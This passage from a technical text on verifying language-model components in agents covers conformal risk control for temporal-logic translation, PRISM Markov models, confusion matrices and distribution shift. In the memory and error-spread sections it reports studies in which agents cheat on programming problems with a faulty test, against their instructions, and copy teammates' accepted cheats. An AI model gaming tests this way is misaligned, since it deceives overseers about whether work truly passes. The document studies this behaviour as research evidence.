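A planner needs one formula rather than a set of candidates. SCP-NL2TL, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore takes a complete formula from any translator and either accepts or withholds it. It doesn't need the translator's probabilities, and it doesn't query a second translator or the user.

The system decides whether to withhold a formula by averaging two scores, and a higher average means a more doubtful formula. For the first score, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another grades how well the result matches the original instruction in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. In one example, the instruction was that if one condition holds, another must hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The formula applied the time window to the whole rule instead of to the consequence,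 so the grading model gave the time limits only 40 points out of 100, and the system withheld the formula. The second score comes from translating the instruction five times, and it rises as fewer of the translations agree.

Wang and colleagues set the acceptance threshold with conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction to other measures of error. With 99 calibration instructions and a limit of 10%, the method accepts as many formulas as possible, starting with the least doubtful, while keeping the number of wrong ones accepted to at most nine. Suppose we add a new instruction and treat each of the 100 in turn as the new one, with the other 99 used to set the threshold. At most ten of the 100 can have a formula that is both accepted and wrong. By exchangeability, the probability that the actual new instruction is one of these is at most 10/100.

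They tested this on three formal languages. Signal temporal logic adds time intervals to linear temporal logic, and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations such as "inside". GPT-5.2 translated into the two temporal logics and a smaller fine-tuned model into SpaTiaL. For comparison, they also used the ordinary conformal cutoff on the same scores to decide which formulas to accept. With a limit of 10%, the shares of all instructions that led to a wrong accepted formula were:

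| Language and difficulty | Accept everything | Ordinary conformal cutoff | SCP-NL2TL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal temporal logic, easy | 42% | 33% | 7% |
| Signal temporal logic, medium | 43% | 33% | 10% |
| Signal temporal logic, hard | 55% | 37% | 9% |
| Linear temporal logic, easy | 65% | 57% | 0% (withheld everything) |
| Linear temporal logic, medium | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Linear temporal logic, hard | 50% | 27% | 10% |
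| SpaTiaL, hard | 31% | 6% | 9% |

All figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. The ordinary cutoff controls coverage, and a stricter coverage target raises the cutoff, so more wrong formulas are accepted. The ordinary cutoff stayed within the limit only with the better translator. SCP-NL2TL stayed within the limit throughout, although on the easy linear temporal logic instructions it could do so only by accepting nothing. Those instructions were short, but nearly all the errors in translating them involved the choice or nesting of operators, which the scores detect poorly.

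The 10% limit applies to all instructions, including those for which the system withholds the formula. For signal temporal logic as a whole, the system accepted only about 35% of the formulas, so the limit allows up to 0.10/0.35, or 29%, of the accepted formulas to be wrong. That is better than the 47% error rate without selection, but the limit does not guarantee that an accepted formula is 90% reliable. In SpaTiaL, where the system accepted 89%, the limit allows about 11% of the accepted formulas to be wrong.

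The acceptance rate is low because the scores don't separate correct translations from wrong ones well. At this translator's error rate, perfect scores would let the system accept 63% of the formulas, and useless ones would let it accept 21%. Agreement between repeated translations into signal temporal logic is a particularly weak signal. When the translations disagreed, 78% were wrong, but 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed. On its own, this score couldn't support any limit below 27%.

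Confident mistakes of this type are a problem for ConformalNL2LTL because it also measures confidence by repetition. If neither model ever proposes the correct piece, the command gets the highest possible score of 1. With 200 calibration commands and a 99% target, two such commands would push the cutoff to 1, and the prediction sets would have to include every possible answer.

SCP-NL2TL's limit also applies only on average across common and rare cases. If 5% of the care robot's messages report distress, a 10% limit would allow the system to accept a wrong translation for every one of them. Wang and colleagues calibrated each difficulty level separately, but the robot can't sort messages by their true label in advance. A developer can instead compute one threshold from distress messages and another from the rest, then use the stricter one for every message. Each group's limit then holds,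 because a stricter threshold can only reduce the number of wrong translations the system accepts.

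## Putting language-model errors into the Markov model

A developer who has calibrated the care robot's language model knows that its prediction sets contain the true label for at least 90% of messages. It is tempting to put that figure straight into the PRISM model, as if it came from a confusion matrix:

```
[] distress=1 -> 0.9:(distress_est'=1) + 0.1:(distress_est'=0);
```

Coverage doesn't support this line. The 90% is an average over all messages, and the language model may do far worse on the few that report distress. Coverage also counts a set with both labels as a success, even though it leaves the robot without an answer. If the predicate has more than two values, coverage doesn't show which wrong value the robot will believe.

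Counting two-label sets as successes can also make a model too optimistic, because all the errors can fall on the single answers. Suppose the error level is 10% and 600 of every 1,000 messages get a single answer. Up to 100 of those 600 answers, or one in six, may then be wrong. A model that gives a single answer with probability 0.6 and then makes an error with probability 0.1 would produce only 60 wrong answers. Lowering the error level to 6% may not help enough, because a stricter level produces more two-label sets. If the share of single answers fell to 45%, up to 13% of them could still be wrong.

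For each true label, the Markov chain needs the probability that the robot believes each value and the probability that it asks a person. A developer can measure these probabilities directly or use coverage to bound them.

### Measuring the translator's confusion matrix

A developer can build a translator's confusion matrix from labeled messages, as for the camera classifier. But a language model usually picks its words at random, so the same message can get different answers on different runs. Small changes in the input's wording also matter. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) gave several models an opening about why "the player" won and computed the probability that the continuation would lean toward male terms. The probability was much higher when they replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or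 "jock".

A test set should therefore contain several wordings of each situation and several runs of each wording. Suppose a developer collects 100 situations in which a resident is in distress, words each in five ways, and runs the translator four times on each wording. If 200 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, the usual 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.087 to 0.114, but it assumes 2,000 independent trials. If the answers about each situation always agree, the test has only 100 independent cases, and the interval widens to 0.049 to 0.176. A simple remedy is to compute the interval from one randomly chosen answer per situation and use the other answers to find out how errors repeat.

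A 10% error rate could mean that the language model gets every situation wrong in 10% of runs, or that it gets a tenth of the situations wrong in every run. In the first case, the Markov model can draw a new error for each run, and a majority vote over three runs lowers the rate to 2.8%. In the second, voting doesn't lower the rate, and the Markov model has to keep the error for as long as the situation lasts.

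A translator that writes whole formulas has no fixed list of outputs to use as the matrix's columns. The developer can instead group wrong formulas by their effect on the agent, for example into those that change nothing, those that make it fail its task and those that make it break a safety rule. This keeps the matrix small, but someone has to work out the effect of each wrong formula.

Using another translator's error rate is risky because published rates vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4o on the delivery robot's commands. The reviewers gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of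 which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Using coverage as a worst-case bound

Calibrating each label separately gives a guarantee that fits a Markov model better than overall coverage does. Suppose the robot's message predicate has three values: fine, upset and emergency. The robot does nothing for "fine", phones a relative for "upset" and calls an ambulance for "emergency". With a 10% error level for each label, the prediction set for a message about a real emergency contains "emergency" with probability at least 0.9. The robot acts only when the set contains exactly one label and otherwise sends the message to a person, including when the set is empty.

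An MDP can represent exactly this much knowledge and leave everything else to the checker:

```
mdp
module emergency_message
  s   : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 new, 1 set has the truth, 2 anything, 3 done
  est : [0..3] init 3;  // 0 fine, 1 upset, 2 emergency, 3 person decides
  [] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=3) & (est'=2);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=3) & (est'=3);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (est'=0);
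  [] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (est'=1);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (est'=2);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (est'=3);
  [] s=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

With probability 0.9 the set contains the truth, so the robot either estimates "emergency" or asks. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the checker uses whichever outcome is worst for the requirement. If the requirement is that help arrives quickly, the worst wrong answer is "fine", and `Pmax=? [ F est=0 ]` returns 0.1. For a resident who is only upset, the worst answer in a similar module is "emergency" if the requirement limits needless ambulances. The developer doesn't have to estimate how the language model's errors are divided among the wrong labels.

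The query `Pmax=? [ F (s=3 & est=3) ]` returns 1, because coverage sets no limit on how often the robot asks a person. If that person misjudges 2% of the messages they see, then in the checker's worst case the robot asks about every message it can, and the bound on misreading an emergency rises to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.118. If test messages show that the robot asks about at most 40% of emergencies, the bound falls to 0.108. The developer therefore has to measure separately how often the robot asks, and put an interval on that rate.

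Each label's 0.9 coverage is also only an average over calibration sets. Even with the stricter cutoff, the 94th smallest of 99 scores, a label has about a 6% chance of coverage below 0.9. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of three labels falls below 0.9 is at most 18%, so the checker's answer has only 82% confidence unless the developer collects more messages.

The guarantee covers one message at a time. If a resident sends three messages about the same emergency, the probability of missing all three can't be taken as 0.1³, because the translator may misread them all for the same reason. The guarantee only bounds that probability by 0.1. False alarms are harder to bound. Over 60 harmless messages, each with up to a 10% chance of a wrong answer, the bound on the probability of at least one false alarm is 1, which is useless. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would take an error level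 of 1 in 6,000, and so about 6,000 calibration messages for that label. Coverage is therefore practical for bounding missed emergencies but poorly suited to bounding rare false alarms.

A developer could also count how often the translator misses emergencies and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around the rate, without any prediction sets. With such a confusion matrix, the developer measures the error rate of the translator as it is. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses the error rate in advance and then measures how many questions a person has to answer to keep it there.

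### What researchers have checked so far

No published study appears to put a language-model translator's measured error rates into a PRISM or Storm model. Related work has used language models to choose actions, modeled the text they produce, or learned a Markov chain from an agent's past runs.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, a paper from October 2025, let a language model act as the strategy of an MDP. Their tool describes the current state in a prompt, asks the model for an action, works out which states could follow, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain that Storm can check. They fixed the random seeds, so the model always gives the same answer in the same state, and all remaining randomness comes from the environment. They tested five small open models on three simple tasks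 and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Falls into water on a frozen lake | Goes bankrupt trading stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

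These models are far weaker than current ones, so the table is mainly evidence that the method works. It also shows why checking a single requirement can mislead. Mistral never falls into the water, but it never reaches the goal either, because its chain has only four reachable states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. The method needs one query per state, and DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

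The study of openings such as "the player won because", published a month earlier, models text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds a token with the probability that the language model gives it. The study's tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 0.8 or a maximum of 15 tokens in the main experiment. All other continuations go to a final state that it doesn't explore further. For Mistral 7B, five tokens already produced about 255,000 states, and the calculation took over 13 hours. The probability of a male-leaning continuation was 0.0365, compared with 0.003 for a female-leaning one.

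Both figures are lower limits. If the tool drops up to 20% of the probability at each of five steps, up to two-thirds of the total can end in the unexplored state, and more where the 15-token limit applies. The method is much better suited to a translator that answers with a single label, because one step is enough. A developer with access to the token probabilities can then calculate exactly how often each message would get each label, without repeated runs. A person must still judge whether the label is right.

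Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learned a chain from an agent's own behavior. For a household agent, the states record facts such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They counted how often one state followed another in 30 recorded runs per task, and PRISM then computed the probability of staying safe from each state. If it fell below a threshold, the monitor stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. Without the monitor, the agent, which used GPT-4o mini, behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks:

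| Response when the chance of staying safe falls below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor clearly reduced unsafe behavior, but its probabilities are rough. Certifying them to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would have taken between 530 and 100,000 runs per task, instead of the 30 used. To avoid zero probabilities, the method adds 1 to the count of every possible transition. If the agent visited a state ten times and that state has five possible next states, any next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/15. In a separate test with a driving system, the learned model's estimated probability of staying safe was below 0.5 in 75% of runs in which nothing went wrong. This suggests that the model exaggerated the risk, although the figure covers only runs that turned out safe.

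The chain also mixes errors that the earlier sections kept apart, because misreading an instruction and choosing a bad action both appear only as transitions between states. In the driving test, the states come from the car's perception software, so the model has no separate variable for what is really on the road. Koohestani's AgentGuard (2025) also builds probabilistic models of agents for verification, but people have to define its states by hand, according to *ATLAS* (2026). *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) groups AgentGuard with tools that move from testing before release toward checking while the agent runs.

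The closest work to a model with measured translation errors comes mostly from Google DeepMind and uses neither PRISM nor Storm. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write an agent's security policy as logical rules whose inputs can be wrong. They propose testing a component, such as a language model that detects personal data, on labeled examples and taking the Clopper-Pearson upper limit of its failure rate. They then use linear programming to find the highest probability of a violation, however the failures are correlated.

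In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.272. In the worst case, the removal fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A policy that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the agent under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the independence assumption. Their bounds assume that an attacker can't raise the failure rates, for example by writing text designed to fool the detector.

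### Agents with long memories

A Markov chain can model any agent if its state includes everything the agent remembers. For a language model, that means the entire conversation, which quickly becomes impossible to model: LLMCHECKER had 255,000 states after five tokens. Practical models therefore describe a conversation with a few variables, but conversations with the same values for those variables may lead to different behavior. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this as a primary threat to their results, and their statistical guarantee doesn't cover it.

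*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives direct evidence of such a dependence on the past. Agents in the study got programming problems with one faulty test, so they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents first saw a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When they then got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. A Markov chain whose state included only the agent's current problem and record would give both groups the same probability of cheating.

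One remedy is to add a variable for whether the agent has seen an accepted cheat, just as the fall model includes the previous report. Another is to limit what the agent remembers. In a follow-up experiment, a new agent worked on the second problem and knew about the first only from its predecessor's notes, and the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. The care robot's translator could likewise read each message in a new conversation, so that an earlier misreading can't influence a later one. But it would lose useful context, since a message such as "it's worse than yesterday" makes sense only with yesterday's message.

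A developer can also test whether a chain has enough memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a tool from April 2026 that groups the steps of recorded runs into states and fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure. It then tests whether the chain predicts the right distribution of times to success, and whether knowing the last two states predicts the next one better than knowing only the last. On 15 artificial data sets in which the next state depended on the last two, the memory test rejected every chain and the timing test rejected none, so a chain can reproduce the overall timing and still have the wrong structure.

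On seven further artificial data sets, the tool fitted a chain to 200 runs and predicted the success rate of another 200 at every time limit with an error of at most 0.053. But a Markov chain generated these runs, so the result isn't evidence that real agents behave like one. The tool hasn't yet been tested on real runs with enough detail about each step, and linking it to PRISM and Storm is future work. Its memory test compares only one step of memory with two, so it could miss an agent that reacts to something from 20 steps earlier.

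### Errors that repeat or spread

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors build up in the frontier model GPT-6 Astra over chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers, each starting from the previous result. A calibration run gave an error rate of 0.049 per step. If errors are independent, a whole chain succeeds with probability 0.951¹⁶ ≈ 0.448. In the test, 51 of 100 chains succeeded, a difference that chance could explain. But the error rate varied sharply between starting numbers, so a single independent rate didn't describe repeated answers to the same step. An average rate can therefore predict a chain of different steps well enough but mislead a developer who plans to ask the same question several times.

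If a translator succeeds on 70% of messages and three attempts at the same message are independent, all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If instead half the messages are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but all three attempts fail with probability (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.063. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that hidden differences of this kind always make repeated attempts less useful than they would be if they were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where a tool misses the same data every time, a second pass doesn't reduce the risk at all.

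Errors in different components can also have a common cause. A resident who has collapsed behind the sofa may be both hard to see and too confused to write clearly. Suppose the fall classifier and the translator each miss 10% of emergencies. The probability that both miss a given emergency is 0.01 if their errors are independent, and can be as high as 0.1 if they are not.

One agent's behavior can change another's. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each cheated independently with probability 0.04, all three would cheat with probability 0.00006. When each one instead sees the work of those before it, the probability is about 0.04 · 0.94 · 0.94 ≈ 0.035, more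 than 500 times higher. A Markov model can represent this dependence with one extra variable for whether the record contains an accepted cheat.

The probabilities in such a model depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Labeling a cheat as rejected lowered copying but didn't stop it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than after. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

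Cheating on a programming test is also different from misreading a message, and nobody seems to have measured whether misreadings spread in the same way. Even for cheating, the first step of the chain is hard to estimate, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In one experiment, agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In another, adding one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

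## Checking whether the error rates hold in new conditions

Developers measure an agent's error rates on cases from one time and place, then use the agent somewhere else. If the error rates change, the computed risk may be wrong even if the calculation is correct. For example, adding one sentence to the instructions made cheating much more common among Vaid's lone agents, and a classifier's miss rate can depend just as strongly on the light in a room.

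### Two kinds of shift

William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal's *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* distinguishes two ways conditions can change. In a policy-induced shift, which the paper calls control-based, the agent behaves differently than it did during data collection, so it visits different states. In a deployment shift, the error rates change within a given state.

The taxiing network read the heading correctly for 67% of planes pointing straight, 96% of those pointing left and 52% of those pointing right, and for 70% of the whole test set. If a new controller kept the plane pointing straight half the time and right the other half, overall accuracy would fall to about 60%, even though the network's accuracy in each state would be unchanged. The developer can account for this without new data by replacing the controller's commands in the Markov model and keeping the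 confusion matrix. The checker then works out how often the plane reaches each state. If snow covers the taxiway, however, the rates in every row of the matrix may change, and the developer has to measure them again.

The error rates in each row hold under a new policy only if the states include everything that affects the errors. The invented obstacle detector, for example, had an average detection rate of about 0.61 between 20 and 40 meters, but with a more cautious controller that always stayed beyond 30 meters, its rate in the same bin would be only about 0.50. The same problem arises when the model omits any other factor that affects the errors, such as speed, which blurs images.

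Scarbro and Mangal warn that the conditions an agent meets never exactly match the data behind its perception model. They therefore use intervals, which allow the true rates to differ from the measured ones. But an interval's width depends on the size of the test set, not on how much conditions are likely to change. Ten misses in 100 falls gave an interval of 0.049 to 0.176, which would still contain the miss rate if it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 in a new home. A thousand misses in 10,000 falls give about 0.094 to 0.106, which would not contain 0.12. A developer who tests on more falls therefore gets a tighter bound for the old conditions but less protection in new ones. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within the learned intervals.

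### The care robot by day and by night

The care robot's classifier misses 10% of falls, which gave a probability of 0.001 for three misses in a row if errors are independent. Suppose that it actually misses 1 fall in 15 by day and 0.4 of them at night, and that 10% of falls happen at night. The average miss rate is still 0.9 · 1/15 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.1. But the light stays the same for all three checks after a fall, so the probability of three misses in a row is

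0.9 · (1/15)³ + 0.1 · 0.4³ ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0064 = 0.0067

This is almost seven times as high as 0.001, and 96% of it comes from the night. The robot still meets its requirement to call within three checks with probability 0.99. It no longer does if the share of falls at night rises above about 15%:

| Share of falls at night | Average miss rate | Three misses in a row | Calls within three checks with probability 0.99? |
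|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0067 | yes |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.013 | no |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.032 | no |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.064 | no |

In PRISM, the developer can leave the share as an open constant and try several values:

```
dtmc
const double q;             // share of falls at night
module fall_by_light
  light  : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 undecided, 1 day, 2 night
  misses : [0..3] init 0;
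  called : bool init false;
  [] light=0 -> (1-q):(light'=1) + q:(light'=2);
  [] light=1 & misses<3 & !called -> 1/15:(misses'=misses+1) + 14/15:(called'=true);
  [] light=2 & misses<3 & !called -> 0.4:(misses'=misses+1) + 0.6:(called'=true);
  [] light>0 & (misses=3 | called) -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F misses=3 ]` returns 0.0067 for q = 0.1 and 0.032 for q = 0.5. If the share q is unknown, the developer can turn the model into an MDP in which the light is a nondeterministic choice. The maximum probability is then 0.064.

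If the model has no variable for the light, a rise in night falls increases the miss rate for the state "fallen" from 0.10 to 0.23. This is outside the interval from 100 test falls and would invalidate the model. A model that includes the light can handle the shift, because the day and night miss rates stay the same and only the mix of states changes. But each rate is then estimated from fewer falls. If only 10 of the 100 test falls happened at night and the classifier missed 4 of them, the 95% interval for the night miss rate runs from 0.12 to 0.74. The probability of three misses in a row at night could then be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.40.

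The robot can cause such a change itself. Suppose a new rule makes it walk beside the resident by day, and this prevents eight in nine daytime falls. For every 100 falls before the rule, 90 by day and 10 at night, there are now 10 by day and 10 at night. Half of all falls are now at night, so the robot fails its requirement. Yet the resident is better off, with 80 fewer falls and a slight drop in the expected number that go unnoticed for three checks, from 0.67 to 0.64. A requirement of the form "after a fall, the robot calls in time with probability 0.99" can fail because the robot has prevented the falls that are easiest to notice. A limit on the number of unnoticed falls per year would avoid this problem, but it requires an estimate of how often the resident falls.

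### Coverage when the mix of messages changes

Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over a particular mix of cases, so it can fail under a shift caused only by the policy. In the earlier example, 5% of messages reported distress. The prediction sets never contained the right answer for those messages and contained it for 94.7% of the others, so overall coverage was 90%. Suppose the robot starts asking the resident every evening how they feel, and the share of messages reporting distress rises to 20%. Coverage falls to 0.8 · 0.947 ≈ 76%, although neither the language model nor the wording of each kind of message has changed.

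Calibrating each label separately solves this problem for the same reason that the rows of a confusion matrix still hold under a new controller. Coverage stays at 90% among messages that really report distress, however common those messages become. A deployment shift breaks this guarantee too. After a stroke, for example, the resident might write in fragments that the model misreads. The correct label would then get higher scores than it did in calibration, and the old cutoff would exclude it too often.

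An agent that learns while it works causes a further difficulty, because its observations depend on one another and are generally not exchangeable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the agent's policy in each round depends on what it has observed so far and also determines what it will observe next. If the care robot asks more questions after an alarming message, for instance, reordering the messages would change their joint distribution.

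### Testing old intervals against new data

A developer who moves the robot to a second flat needs to know whether the old intervals still contain the error rates. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Jordan Peper and three colleagues build an interval MDP from labeled data in one environment and use PRISM to compute a lower bound on the probability of safe behavior. They then collect labeled data in the new environment and measure how well they agree with the model.

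For each state, they start with a flat prior, which treats every possible set of error rates as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. The result is a probability distribution over the new error rates. They draw many samples from it and count how many lie entirely within the old intervals. The share that does is the agreement for that state. The following examples apply this calculation to the care robot, with the old interval of 0.049 to 0.176 for its miss rate:

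| Falls labeled in the new flat | Missed | Agreement with the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 23 | 0.07 |

The classifier missed exactly 10% of the 20 falls in the top row, the same rate as before, but agreement is only 0.66 because 20 falls are too few to rule out other rates. Low agreement can therefore mean that conditions have changed or that the developer has too little data. The robot would miss 23 falls if half the falls happened at night, and with that many misses the old interval is almost certainly wrong.

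The combined guarantee consists of the agreement and the old model's lower bound on the probability of safe behavior. If agreement is 0.78 and the bound is 0.58, one can be 78% confident that the agent behaves safely with probability at least 0.58 in the new environment. If agreement is 0, the old model supports no claim about the new environment. Wider intervals contain the new rates more often, which raises agreement, but they can lower the safety bound because the checker takes the worst case over a larger range of rates. Intervals from 0 to 1 would always contain the new rates but would give no safety guarantee.

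Peper and colleagues tested this on the simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. They shifted its estimates of the waypoint's position by a constant amount and collected 1,000 runs in each environment:

| Shift in the estimates | Runs that succeeded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten shifted environments had an agreement of 0, so almost any threshold would separate them from the unchanged ones. The test was easy because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the range PRISM had computed, whose lower end was 0.58. They left out every shift between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't classify it conclusively. A developer is more likely to face a change that lowers success from 100% to 80%, and the experiment provides no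 evidence about how agreement responds to a change that small. The waypoint agent also has no camera, and Peper and colleagues tested their second system, a simulated car that estimates its position from images, only at the noise level used to build its model.

Agreement was only 0.65 to 0.78 even when conditions had not changed, probably because each state needs its own data and many states had little. Peper and colleagues call the method sample-inefficient for this reason. Shrinking the tiles to 0.5 units, which had sharply raised the guaranteed success probability, lowered agreement from 0.46 to 0.41.

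The reported agreement is also the median over all states. Peper and colleagues chose it because the lowest value is often low only for lack of data. But the median can be high even when the old rates are badly wrong in one state. Suppose agreement is 0.97 in the kitchen, 0.96 in the bedroom, 0.95 in the living room, 0.94 in the hall and 0 in the bathroom, where steam blinds the camera. The median is 0.95, even though a resident who slips in the shower would get no help.

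Their theorem requires the old model to contain the whole new system, so the rates in all states must lie within their intervals at once. Since the method treats each state's rates separately, the probability of this is the product of the individual values and can't exceed the lowest of them. For the five rooms it is 0. Even 100 states with an agreement of 0.99 each would give only 0.37. The median is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't support the confidence level in the theorem. They suggest concentrating future tests on the states that most affect the computed probability, which would help with both problems.

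### One matrix for each condition

A developer who can list the conditions in advance doesn't need a test for unknown shifts. Watson and colleagues measured separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images of the taxiway, which gave risks between 0.03 and 0.55 depending on the light. For each condition, they computed a table of the probability of getting from each starting state to each end state in 20 steps, and the chance of an error on the way. Multiplying these tables gives the risk for any sequence of bright and dark stretches. The tables only have to be computed once, which took 80 seconds, while a direct PRISM calculation for 64 bright stretches in a row took 482 seconds.

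For an unknown sequence, they look for a requirement on the plane's position with two properties. A plane that meets it has at most a chance ε of an error in the next stretch, whatever the light. If no error occurs, the plane also meets the requirement again at the end. Over *k* stretches in any order, the chance of an error is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright stretches alone they proved this with ε = 0.01, so ten stretches have a risk of less than 0.10. With bright and dark in any order they needed ε = 0.306, which gives 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five. (Some of the starting positions behind the earlier figure of 0.55 for two dark stretches do not meet the requirement.)

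Comparing such bounds across conditions can show where the system is safe to use, even if the bound for all conditions together is too high to be useful. Their second example is a simulated model race car that reads laser scans, with left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. For tracks made of all three in any order, the bound is 0.74 per segment. Without left turns, it drops to 0.13. For a car that starts each track in a good position, four left turns in a row have a risk of 0.34, compared with 0.07 for four right turns. They suggest that an expert might allow the car only on tracks without left turns.

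The method assumes that an expert can name all the relevant conditions and has representative labeled data for each. Error rates can depend only on the bin and the listed condition, so the method can't represent gradual shifts such as dusk, which Watson and colleagues leave to future work. The bound allows the light to change in any order, but only between stretches, not at every step. It covers only the listed conditions, so it doesn't account for snow unless the expert listed it.

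### A translator outside its calibration data

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their translator under a severe deployment shift. They calibrated it on commands for a delivery robot, such as picking up a box, and then gave it 200 commands of other types. Some concerned communication, such as relaying a message, some involved conversation with people, and others were about exploring an area and mapping it. The prompts described the new actions, but the cutoffs came from the delivery commands:

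| Target success rate | Success on delivery commands | Success on other commands | Other formulas with user help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 6% |

With a 99% target, failures became about 20 times as common. Sundarsingh and colleagues consider the performance satisfactory for such a large shift, but the system hardly reacted to it. At the 95% target, one formula in five failed, yet the system asked the user about only one in 29, so nobody could have noticed the shift from the number of questions. Most errors occurred because one or both models didn't propose the correct piece often enough to get it into the prediction set. The failures include translations that the user stopped, and the published figures don't separate these from wrong formulas that the robot would have carried out.

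Changing the translator is a shift even if the commands stay the same. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires the same number of repeated answers and the same threshold for merging synonyms in calibration and in use. They also note that the success rate may drop if the person who labeled the calibration commands reads an ambiguous instruction differently from the person who later uses the robot.

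A new version of the language model can have the same effect, even if it is more accurate. Suppose the care robot's old translator labels 90% of messages correctly and is unsure about many of the rest. With a cutoff of 0.8, it returns both labels for the doubtful messages and reaches 95% coverage. A new version labels 93% correctly but always gives its preferred label a probability above 0.95. The other label's score is then above 0.95, which exceeds the cutoff, so every set contains only one label and coverage falls to 93%, below the guaranteed 95%.

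After a change to the model or prompt, the developer can update the cutoff with little work by running the new version on the same calibration messages, because the correct labels don't depend on the model. This works as long as nobody used those messages to choose the version or improve the prompt. A translator's confusion matrix also applies to only one version and one prompt, so the developer has to measure it again after any change. If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, the developer may not find out that the figures are out of date.

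### Conformal methods for known or limited shifts

Several methods extend conformal prediction to data that are not exchangeable, each under a different assumption. Weighted conformal prediction (Tibshirani et al., 2019) corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. It weights each calibration case by how many times as common such inputs are in the new conditions as in the old. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration messages came at night, but half of the new ones do. Each night message gets a weight of 5, and each daytime message 5/9. The cutoff is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, including the weight of the new message. Because the 10 night messages carry half the weight, the 100 messages are only about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones.

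*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states the main conditions for weighting. The developer must know the weights, and the relation between input and correct answer must not change. If "I'm just tired" used to mean that the resident was tired and now means that they are ill, weighting will not help. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that the calibration data must include every kind of input that occurs in use, so weighting cannot correct for messages sent at night if the data contain none.

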